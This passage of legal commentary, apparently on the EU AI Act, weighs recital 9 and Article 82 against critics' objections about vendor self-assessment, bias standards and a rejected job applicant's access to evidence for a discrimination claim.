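The legislature replies in recital 9 that the Act leaves all existing rights and remedies intact, including those under employment and data protection law, and aims to make them more effective through its rules on transparency, documentation and record-keeping. On this view, the critics judge the Act as if it were the whole system of protection, when it is only one part. Neither the vendor's self-assessment nor a standard binds a court that hears Amina's discrimination claim. Under Article 82, an authority can order changes to a tool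 that endangers fundamental rights even if the tool complies with the Act.

The reply largely answers the objection about standards, because a standards body can influence how vendors measure bias but cannot decide what counts as unlawful discrimination. Self-assessment remains a weakness, although outside assessors would also struggle without an agreed measure of fairness. Preventive rules can also protect people who would never exercise their individual rights. Most of the 950 applicants whose applications nobody reads will never suspect the tool, let alone sue, but they all benefit if the vendor finds and corrects a fault before selling it.

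The critics have a stronger case on individual rights. Recital 9 rests on the assumption that the Act's records will strengthen discrimination claims, but the Act gives claimants no access to most of them. Amina has to rely on an equality body taking up her case, a market surveillance authority existing and responding, and a court being able to use what they find. A right to disclosure in court, like the one in the withdrawn directive, would solve much of this problem without changing how vendors assess their tools.
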